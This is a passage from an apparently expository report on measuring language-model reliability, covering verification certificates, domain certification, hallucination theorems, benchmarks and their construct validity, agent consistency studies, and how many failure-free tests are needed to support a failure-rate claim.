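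Llama-3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends these methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The certificate shows that the model's first choice for the next token stays the same while the input varies within a small region. This is real progress, but the certificate covers only one token near one input, which is far less than a conversation.

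Several features of language models make the gap hard to close with faster computers alone. Transformers multiply varying quantities by one another, so uncertainty in one widens the uncertainty in the product. A reply takes hundreds of passes through the network, and each pass depends on earlier tokens chosen partly at random. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing verifiers deal with a fixed relation between input and output and cannot handle this combination of randomness and repetition. A proof about inputs close to one prompt also doesn't cover the next prompt, which may be on another subject.

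### The missing specification

A computer with no limits could run the model on all 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs of 100 tokens, then on every longer input the service accepts, and list the exact probability of every reply. The assessor still couldn't get $F(x)$, the chance of failure on each input, from this list alone, because someone would have to decide which replies are failures.

A specification for the question "When did this bridge open?" must contain the date or a way to find it. A complete specification for a general assistant would need to cover every fact people might ask about, as well as what counts as a fair summary or a tactful letter. More computing power wouldn't supply this information, because it consists of facts about the world and what people want.

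Work on image classifiers avoids the problem by using a weaker requirement. A person labels a photograph, and the classifier must keep giving that label when the pixels change slightly. This is reasonable because a slightly darker photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Text has no equally dependable rule. "Give 5 mg" and "Give 50 mg" differ by one character, and the right response to one may be dangerous for the other.

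Some requirements on text have an exact specification. A program can check whether a reply is valid in some data format, or whether it contains a customer's bank card number from a given list. But Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in every case whether a piece of code is secure. Their guarantees depend on the oracle the user supplies to judge the text, which may be a trained classifier. If the classifier misses a third of toxic replies, a correct proof about its verdicts does not rule out those replies.

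### Keeping a model on topic

One way around this is to prove something weaker than correctness. For example, a company that runs a health chatbot may want assurance that nobody can trick it into explaining tax fraud. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents a method, VALID, that gives such an assurance for every possible prompt.

VALID uses two models. The general model $L$ writes the replies. The guide model $G$ is much smaller and has learned only from text on the permitted topic. It never sees the user's prompt. For a prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

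1. $L$ writes a reply $y$, which is $N$ tokens long.
2. The system computes $L(y \mid x)$, the probability that $L$ gives this reply after the prompt, and $G(y)$, the probability that the guide gives the same text with no prompt at all.
3. It accepts the reply if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, where the operator chooses $k$.
4. If the reply fails the test, $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times in total. After that the system abstains.

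The probability that the whole system $M$ returns a particular reply then has a limit:

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

On any one attempt, the system returns $y$ only if $L$ writes it and it passes the test. It passes only if its probability under $L$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. The system makes at most $T$ attempts, so the probability that it returns $y$ is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt $x$, so it also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

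In an example from Emde and colleagues, $L$ gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratio between the models is therefore 2 per token for an on-topic reply and 10 for an off-topic one. With $k = 2$, the test allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so the system accepts the on-topic reply and rejects the off-topic one. If the off-topic reply is ten tokens long and $T$ is 1, no prompt can make the system return it with a probability above $(4 \times 0.01)^{10}$, or about one in 100 trillion.

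The largest experiment was in medicine. It used Llama-3-8B as the general model and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic samples were general-knowledge questions and answers. If the operator accepts losing 10% of good medical answers, 95% of the off-topic samples have a limit below one in ten billion.

Tighter limits lowered accuracy because the system also rejected more correct answers. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions without the system, 66.7% when every off-topic sample had to have a limit of one in 100,000, and 47.7% when the required limit was one in ten billion.

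The limit applies to each possible reply separately, so the total probability of an off-topic reply can be much higher. Emde and colleagues describe an operator that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year, and they recommend a limit of about one in a billion. At about 315 million requests a year, any particular off-topic reply would appear less than once a year on average. But there are countless possible off-topic replies. If there were a million forbidden replies, each with a probability exactly at the limit, the guarantee would allow 315,000 off-topic replies a year. The actual number is probably far lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that. Nobody can list all the forbidden replies either, so in practice the operator checks the limit on a finite collection of examples.

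A reply can also be on topic but wrong. The guide checks only the text of the reply, so a tax chatbot might accept "Once a year." as an answer to how often someone should shower. Emde and colleagues give this example and add that the guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For the parent with the syrup, the guide might accept either "7 millilitres" or "70 millilitres", because both are on the topic of medicine.

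### Proofs of correctness for very small transformers

Proofs that a transformer gives right answers exist only for toy tasks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied single-layer transformers that read a list of numbers and output the largest. This task has a complete specification and a finite set of inputs. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A computer can check the model's answer for every list, which is already a proof, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

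A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the network works. For example, a researcher who studies the parameters might find that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output. The proof can then compute the least weight that the largest number could receive and the most interference that the other numbers could cause. It covers every list with a large enough margin without running the network on any of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a lower bound on accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. Subtracting that bound from 1 gives an assessor an upper limit on the failure probability for the same operational profile.

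The method is limited because any simple explanation of a real network is only approximate, and the small errors have no pattern that a proof could use. A worst-case proof has to assume that they all shift the output towards the wrong answer, so the guaranteed accuracy falls as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle. They suggest assuming typical behaviour instead of the worst case, which might well work for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof. Their networks also lacked several components of practical language models.

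### Certificates for a family of prompts

A sampling certificate gives a confidence bound on a model's failure rate across a defined family of prompts, but does not guarantee a result for every input. To compute the bound, the tester writes a program that generates prompts from the family and draws a random sample.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) did this for questions about linked facts with a method called QuaCer-C. Their program uses a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts that might link a film to its director and the director to a birthplace. It picks a chain of connections at random and turns it into a question, accompanied by supporting and distracting passages. The graph also supplies the right answer, which serves as the specification for that question. Similar certificates now exist for bias, multi-turn conversations and agents' choice of tools, and *Lumos* (2025) extends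 certification to whole systems that contain a language model.

These certificates are guarantees, but only for the family of prompts that the program generates. The program is an operational profile, but its author invented the prompt frequencies, so they may not match actual use.

BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, improves on the treatment of each single prompt by using the probabilities that the model computes for its next token. The ordinary method, running a prompt many times and counting the bad replies, can easily miss a rare one. BEAVER starts with the empty reply, repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply, and keeps three running totals, for replies that satisfy the oracle, violate it or are still unfinished.

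Suppose the satisfying replies found so far have a total probability of 0.70, the violating ones 0.20 and the unfinished ones 0.10. The chance of a satisfying reply is then between 0.70 and 0.80, with no statistical uncertainty. If the operator requires 0.95, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky, because more computation would only narrow the range.

This works for language models of practical size. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method that also gave valid guarantees. Wadhwa and colleagues then drew prompts at random from a family in which hostile instructions surround the same request. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in that family were risky.

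So far, such methods have been more useful for proving models unsafe than for proving them safe. To certify a prompt as safe, the program must account for almost all the probability, which is divided among a very large number of possible replies when replies are long. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of only about 0.00003, and nearly 19,000 such replies would be needed to account for half of the total. But a rare failure may be the one that matters, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier ways of estimating rare behaviour did not guarantee accuracy.

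### Checking the answer instead of the model

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so the model itself doesn't have to be reliable. Lean, for example, is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its small core, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. If a language model writes 10,000 faulty proofs and one valid one, the kernel should accept only the valid one. The user has to trust the kernel and the axioms behind the proof, but not the model.

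Lean's guarantee covers the statement as written in its formal language, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both numbers are natural numbers. A theorem that looks familiar can therefore have a different meaning, and a model that translates the user's question into Lean may introduce such a difference without anyone noticing. A person still has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

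The same approach can check a program against a formal specification, as Leroy's team did for CompCert. It can also confirm that 14 × 10 ÷ 20 = 7, but it can't confirm that the leaflet prescribes 10 milligrams per kilogram or that the child weighs 14 kilograms. Most questions people ask a chatbot depend on premises like these.

Using a proof checker also does not remove the need for a failure rate. A model with a checker delivers either a proof or nothing, and delivering nothing is a failure for the mathematician who asked for a proof. How often this happens depends on the model and on the problems people bring, so an assessor has to measure it like any other failure probability.

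### Theorems about unavoidable errors

Some mathematical results about hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, rest on assumptions too narrow to show that language models can never be reliable, although people often cite them as proof of this.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 documents, each giving one person's birthday, and 2,000 of these birthdays appear only once. By a classic estimate from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the next document has about a 20% chance (2,000 out of 10,000) of giving a person's birthday that has not yet appeared.

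A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so it must put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. Since it has no information about which dates are right, and only one in 365 is, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. The training documents contain no errors in this example, so clean data would not solve the problem.

The theorem applies to a model that freely generates text like its training data, but not to facts that appear many times in that data or to systematic facts such as sums. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, and developers can give up calibration. Further training can stop a model from giving a birthday it hasn't learned, and its probabilities will then no longer match those of the original text.

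Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument from the theory of computation. They treat a language model as a program that always produces an output, and the truth as a function $f$ that assigns one right answer to every input. They list all the models as $h_1, h_2, h_3, \ldots$ and all the inputs as $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$. They then choose $f(s_1)$ to differ from the answer of $h_1$, $f(s_2)$ to differ from the answers of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong on infinitely many inputs.

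The proof constructs the function $f$ only to contradict the models, and nobody needs a chatbot to compute it. The result shows that no model can be right about every computable function, which does not rule out a model that adds up invoices correctly. Failing on infinitely many inputs also doesn't imply failing often. A model that failed on all inputs longer than a billion tokens, and no others, would have a failure probability of zero if nobody ever sent one. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it accepts only $f(s)$ as correct.

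The third result, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), links writing true statements to recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ a much larger set of plausible errors. Make a test that is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half errors drawn at random from $E$. Any model can take this test as a classifier, if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $c$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong, and $e$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

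$$e \ge 2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold.

The inequality's proof has two parts, one for each kind of mistake a classifier can make on the test. The first is accepting an error as valid. Each accepted error has more than $1/|E|$ of the model's probability, so the misclassified share of $E$ cannot be larger than the chance that the model generates one of those errors. The second is rejecting a valid statement because it falls below the threshold. The model can give all such statements together at most $|V|/|E|$ of its probability. If they are common in the training text, a calibrated model must put more probability than that below the threshold, and the excess can only go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality. If this classifier gets 10% of the test wrong and the last two terms come to 1%, the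 model generates errors at least 19% of the time.

This result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that makes an assistant. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could easily avoid hallucination altogether by using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. They say hallucination persists after further training largely because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

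None of the three theorems sets a minimum for the failure probability of a finished system in a stated use. Suppose 1% of the questions at a company's help desk concern facts that the model saw only once in training. Even if the model got all of them wrong, these errors would add only one percentage point to the system's failure rate, and the system might avoid them by looking the facts up or abstaining. A system that abstains too often is useless, so a reliability claim should state how often the system abstains as well as how often it is wrong.

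### "Guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the most ambitious plan for proofs. It proposes that powerful AI systems come with a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

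VNN-COMP includes a miniature version of this. A small network controls a simulated drone, and a second network, trained to imitate a drone's motion, acts as the world model. The specification is that the drone's flight is stable, and each of the 80 problems covers a different region of possible states. The whole system has 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved that the specification holds in 68 of the problems and found counterexamples in the other 12.

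However, the proofs are about the imitation. Experiments are needed to show whether a real drone moves in the same way, and if it doesn't, it could crash even though the proof is valid. Dickson (2024) makes this objection to the whole programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and argues that nobody has world models detailed enough for the most serious threats from AI.

In the proposal's favour, the verifier could check a plan or controller that an AI system produces, much as Lean checks a proof, so nobody would have to understand the AI itself. Safety can also be easier to specify than good performance. "Never exceed this pressure" is a much shorter requirement than "run the plant well". And AI may reduce the labour involved. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had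 no incorrect results on the main track.

The proposal looks strongest for machinery with well-understood physics and weakest for a general-purpose chatbot. For a chatbot, the world model would have to include people, because the effect of advice depends on who reads it and what they do next. The safety specification would have to define harm, which brings back the problem of the missing specification.

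Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such proposals speculative. In their view, strong assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which is not currently possible for systems that learn from examples. They would put little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards, including conventional software that engineers can verify, so that the complete system can be dependable even if the model isn't.

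Guards also need a clear requirement, because without one they can't detect failures. For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering afterwards. That strategy requires a rough estimate of how many failures to expect, which for now has to come from testing.

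## What do benchmark scores say about reliability in use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, so these are the test results a prospective user is most likely to see. If the tasks were a random sample of the user's own requests, a score of 95% would be good evidence that the model fails on about 5% of them. Benchmark designers rarely choose tasks that way, often for good reasons.

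### Finding failures and counting them

Fault-finding, which Zhao calls debug testing, is the search for failures with hard or suspicious cases. Zhao compares it to driving practice, and compares acceptance testing, which samples ordinary use, to the driving exam. If a learner struggles with hill starts, the instructor may spend a whole hour on them. If the learner stalls ten times in that hour, the instructor learns what to work on, but not how often the learner stalls in ordinary driving. The examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving, though Zhao notes that the exam routes are not necessarily a statistical sample of it.

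Many benchmarks use questions chosen for their difficulty. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. It was designed as a harder test because leading models were scoring over 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so the models used for this screening were bound to score badly at first, however well they handled ordinary requests.

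A benchmark can still be used for acceptance testing if it meets Zhao's conditions: an explicit oracle, a justified link between the choice of tests and the operational profile, and a statistical analysis that gives the uncertainty. For example, a phone company could take a public set of billing conversations, use its own logs to find how often each type of dispute occurs, and weight the results to match. It would also have to show that the conversations in each type resemble those of its customers. The people who build the public set can't do this work in advance, because they don't know who will use the model or for what.

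### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark called a test of reasoning might measure reading comprehension or memory instead. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, from 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

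| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Chooses at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. But the figure on random sampling matters most for a reliability claim, because without random sampling from a defined population, testers have no statistical basis for extending a score to tasks outside the benchmark.

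A random sample also has to come from the right population. One benchmark in the review drew informal passages at random from a collection of scientific papers and tested whether models could rewrite them in academic prose. Its results could support a claim about such passages, but not about the emails people ask a chatbot to improve. Reusing an existing exam can cause a similar mismatch. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that does not allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it does not predict how well the model will perform on problems with larger numbers.

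The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the general pattern. However, random sampling and statistical testing were so uncommon that some disagreement among reviewers would not change the conclusion.

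A benchmark with good construct validity can still be a poor guide to reliability for a particular user. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. But a homework service could not infer its failure probability from a GSM8K score, because its pupils also send photographs of worksheets, half-finished calculations and requests to explain a step. The service could estimate that probability by testing the model on a sample of its own requests, without deciding which abilities they test.

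Scores can also be too high because a model saw the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports contamination in 13.8% of MMLU's questions. If a model got all of those right from memory and failed on 10% of the others, its measured failure rate would be 8.6% instead of 10%, a fairly small error.

Changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. The paper attributes a meaningful part of MMLU performance to familiarity with the original form. Some of the drop may instead come from sensitivity to wording, which also affects answers to questions a model has never seen.

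### At least one success, or no failures

Two measures that testers use for repeated tries can give very different impressions of the same model. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

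If a model solves a task 90% of the time and tries it eight times, the chance that every try fails is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one try succeeds, is therefore nearly 100%, but the chance that all eight succeed is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

When someone can easily pick out a good answer from eight attempts, as a mathematician with a proof checker can, pass@8 is the right figure. An airline that uses an agent to process the same kind of refund for eight customers needs all eight to be correct, so it should look at pass^8.

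For a whole benchmark, testers have to run each task several times, compute pass@8 and pass^8 for each task, and average the results. They can't calculate these figures from the overall score alone, because a model that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also scores 90%, and its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark based on repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that people find easy. For example, one prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task.

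The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires 16 correct answers, because a model must answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four tries. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries, and they passed every family when one success in four tries was enough. When all 16 answers had to be right, they passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, averaging 85.8%. The lowest result among the 12 models featured most prominently in the report was 18.6%.

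*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model passed 92.4% of question families, and a single wrong answer among 16 is enough to fail a family. Each of the top five models got only about 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong, so the article overstates the error rate when it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still gets about one in 13 easy questions wrong.

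Those wrong answers are unevenly spread. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right for only about 61% of families. The top five models did much better than that on average, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. That would help an assessor, because a model that fails often on a few recognisable kinds of task is easier to guard against than one that fails occasionally on everything.

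The exam's questions are easy, but they were selected to expose mistakes. The skills to test were chosen using social media posts about elementary mistakes by language models. New questions were then written, and five models answered each one four times. A question was kept only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and a failure on it would look absurd.

A made-up example shows how much such a filter can raise the failure rate. Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions, and every model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each try at 9,900 of them and a 20% chance at the other 100. The failure rate over all the questions is 0.3%. With 20 tries per question, the filter would keep about 196 of the 9,900 questions and 99 of the other 100. The failure rate on the remaining questions would be 6.8%, more than 20 times as high.

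How much the screening raised failure rates on Humanity's First Exam is unknown. The effect may be smaller for newer models, which may no longer fail the same questions as the five models used in the screening. But the exam's failure rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general. Correcting them would require knowing what the screening removed and how often people ask each kind of question.

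The scores also depend on the mix of tasks. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include images. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, account for 73% of wrong answers. Someone who sends only text would avoid most of these failures, while a company that uses a model to count stock in photographs might see more of them.

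Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the exam's prompts private, which reduces contamination, and the report gives confidence intervals that treat each family as a unit, since answers within a family are related. The exam covers only single replies, without tools or a longer conversation. The organisers also ran a public contest for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and they expect winning entries to shape later versions, so those versions will also favour questions that models find difficult.

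A model can also score well and still draw complaints from users. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on the top-scoring model, partly because it often misjudges what people want it to do. This is one commentator's impression, but an exam made of clear questions with single right answers would be unlikely to detect such misjudgments.

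### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Inconsistency can do more damage when a model acts as an agent, because a bad run may change a booking or charge a customer. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measures inconsistency by running agents repeatedly on two benchmarks. GAIA contains open-ended tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The results cover 24 months of model development at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

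Accuracy rose steadily over that time, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the more structured tasks and barely at all on the open-ended ones. All the models had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The Princeton researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a task, which makes their runs vary more.

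"Reliability" here means more than a low failure probability, because the score combines measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The accompanying paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a working definition for measurement, not a redefinition of the term. In engineering terms, an agent whose accuracy on the same tasks rises from 60% to 80% has become more reliable on them, whatever happens to its consistency, because its failure probability has halved. Consistency can fall as accuracy rises, for example when an agent that always failed at a task starts to succeed half the time.

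The Princeton results are therefore compatible with fewer failures, but they suggest that the remaining failures are still hard to predict. This matters to a company that wants to know when a person should step in. The most recent models also broke fewer safety rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Some of the apparent unreliability came from the benchmark itself. Scores for safety and predictability improved for almost every model on a checked set of tasks without grading errors. Readers also found that an earlier preprint misstated how outcome consistency is calculated, so the later version is the better source for that measure.

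### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

A benchmark score that counts only right answers can rise even when the model gives more wrong ones. For example, an old model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 40, while its successor gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and declines five. The score rises from 40% to 60%, but a user who cannot check the answers now receives 35 false ones instead of 20.

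Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 *Nature* study that compared earlier and later models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The later models avoided fewer questions, but more often gave answers that sounded sensible and were wrong. People who checked the answers often overlooked the mistakes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes the test as covering five areas, including simple arithmetic, geography and science, with 189 participants in the United States and Britain. Zhou and colleagues compared the participants' judgements of difficulty with the models' mistakes, and found no level of difficulty at which the models were free of errors.

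Those models date from 2023 or earlier. Princeton researchers found that recent agents are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but that they have not consistently become better at predicting which tasks they will solve. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the failures.

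Humanity's First Exam shows that leading models in late 2026 still get some easy questions wrong, although it searched for such questions deliberately. Neither project measured how often people accept wrong answers as right, perhaps the most worrying part of the 2024 result.

### What benchmarks do well

Zhao defends public benchmarks as tools for comparing models, guiding development and checking whether an update has made anything worse. Comparing models takes fewer questions if the questions are hard. If one model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and another on 0.2%, then in a test of 1,000 ordinary requests the first will fail about once and the second about twice, which is too few failures to tell them apart. On 100 hard tasks, the same models might fail 20 and 40 times.

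A benchmark compares two models fairly only if the selection of its questions treats both alike. A model that helped screen the questions is at a disadvantage, because the benchmark's creators kept questions it got wrong. Small differences in score can also be due to chance, and most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed did not report the uncertainty in their scores.

A model that scores higher on a benchmark may be less reliable for a particular user. For example, a benchmark might consist of equal numbers of programming tasks and letters. Model A succeeds on 95% of the programming tasks and 85% of the letters, so it scores 90%. Model B succeeds on 87% of the programming tasks and 91% of the letters, so it scores 89%. In an office where 90% of requests are for letters and the rest are for programming, A would fail on 14% of requests and B on 9.4%, if their success rates were the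 same as on the benchmark.

Regression checks avoid most of these difficulties, because the provider compares two versions of one service on the same tasks. If 40 tasks out of 1,000 used to succeed every time and now fail every time, the provider knows something has gone wrong, and engineers can examine those 40 to find the cause. The provider can do this without an operational profile, but needs one to tell customers how many more failures to expect.

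## How much can testing on a sample of real use show?

A provider can avoid many of the problems with benchmarks by testing its model on a random sample of real demands. Even if the model never fails during the test, the results can put an upper limit on its failure probability, but low limits take many tests. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 demands, the provider needs about 300 tests without a failure. For one in a million, it needs about three million.

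### How many tests are enough

If a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want a 95% bound choose $n$ so that this chance is at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A system that fails with probability $p$ or more will then pass the whole series at most one time in 20. For small $p$, the number of tests needed is close to $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. The last column of the table assumes an expert takes five minutes to judge each answer.

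| Claimed limit on failure probability | Tests needed, all without failure | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

Zhao's customer-support example uses the 2.5% limit, and almost any company could manage the ten hours of judging it requires. A limit of one in a million requires 250,000 hours of judging, which is about 140 years of full-time work for one person. A provider that wants a separate claim for each of several categories needs the full number of tests in every category.

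These are minimum numbers because they allow no failures. If the testers allow one failure, they need 188 tests instead of 119 for a limit of 2.5%. Before they start, they have to decide how many failures to allow, because if they keep adding tests until the result looks good, they will accept bad systems more than 5% of the time.

Good systems often fail such a test too. A system that fails on 0.05% of demands has half the failure rate that a limit of 0.1% allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. With a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. In practice, a developer needs a system with a failure rate several times lower than the limit it wants to claim.

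The calculation also depends on the same conditions as a test of reactor software:

- The tests are random draws from the true operational profile. If all the conversations come from one branch of a company, the bound applies only to that branch.
- The outcomes are independent.
- The system stays fixed. If engineers repair it after 2,000 tests, the count starts again from zero, because the repair may have caused a new problem.
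- The oracle is correct. If the judge misses half of all failures, 2,995 clean results support a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

More tests lower the bound, but as Zhao points out, they don't correct an unrepresentative profile, a biased judge or a false assumption of independence.

### Long tasks need much lower failure rates

An agent that fails on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task, because $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37. To complete 99% of such tasks, it can fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

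Flight-control software is an extreme case. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) describes a program that runs ten times a second during a ten-hour flight, or 360,000 times in all. If the chance of a failure during the flight must be below one in a billion, the chance on each run must be below about three in a million billion.

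Testing single steps takes about as much work as testing whole tasks. Setting a limit of 0.01% on the failure rate per step requires 29,956 steps without a failure, which is about 300 tasks of 100 steps. Setting a limit of 1% per task requires 299 tasks without a failure. Testing whole tasks is better because the steps of a real task are not independent. An agent may correct an early mistake, or the mistake may ruin every later step, and a test of whole tasks counts both outcomes correctly.

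### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A large service also needs low failure rates because it handles so many requests. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this requirement isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the software is only one of many critical systems on board.

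Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test of such software would take. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how confident a person should be after a long run without failures. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a description of what the person believed before the test. For a system tested on separate demands, a simple prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The chance of $n$ successes is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all values of $p$, which is $1/(n+1)$. The chance of $2n$ successes is $1/(2n+1)$ in the same way. So after $n$ successes, the chance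 of $n$ more is

$$\frac{1/(2n+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, there is only about an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. For software that runs continuously, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of running without failure for as long again is exactly one half. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

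Littlewood and Strigini agree with the objection that their prior is unrealistic because nobody is so ignorant about a system before testing it. They therefore work out what someone would have to believe in advance to reach a given conclusion. In one of their examples, a person who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test has added almost nothing to their confidence.

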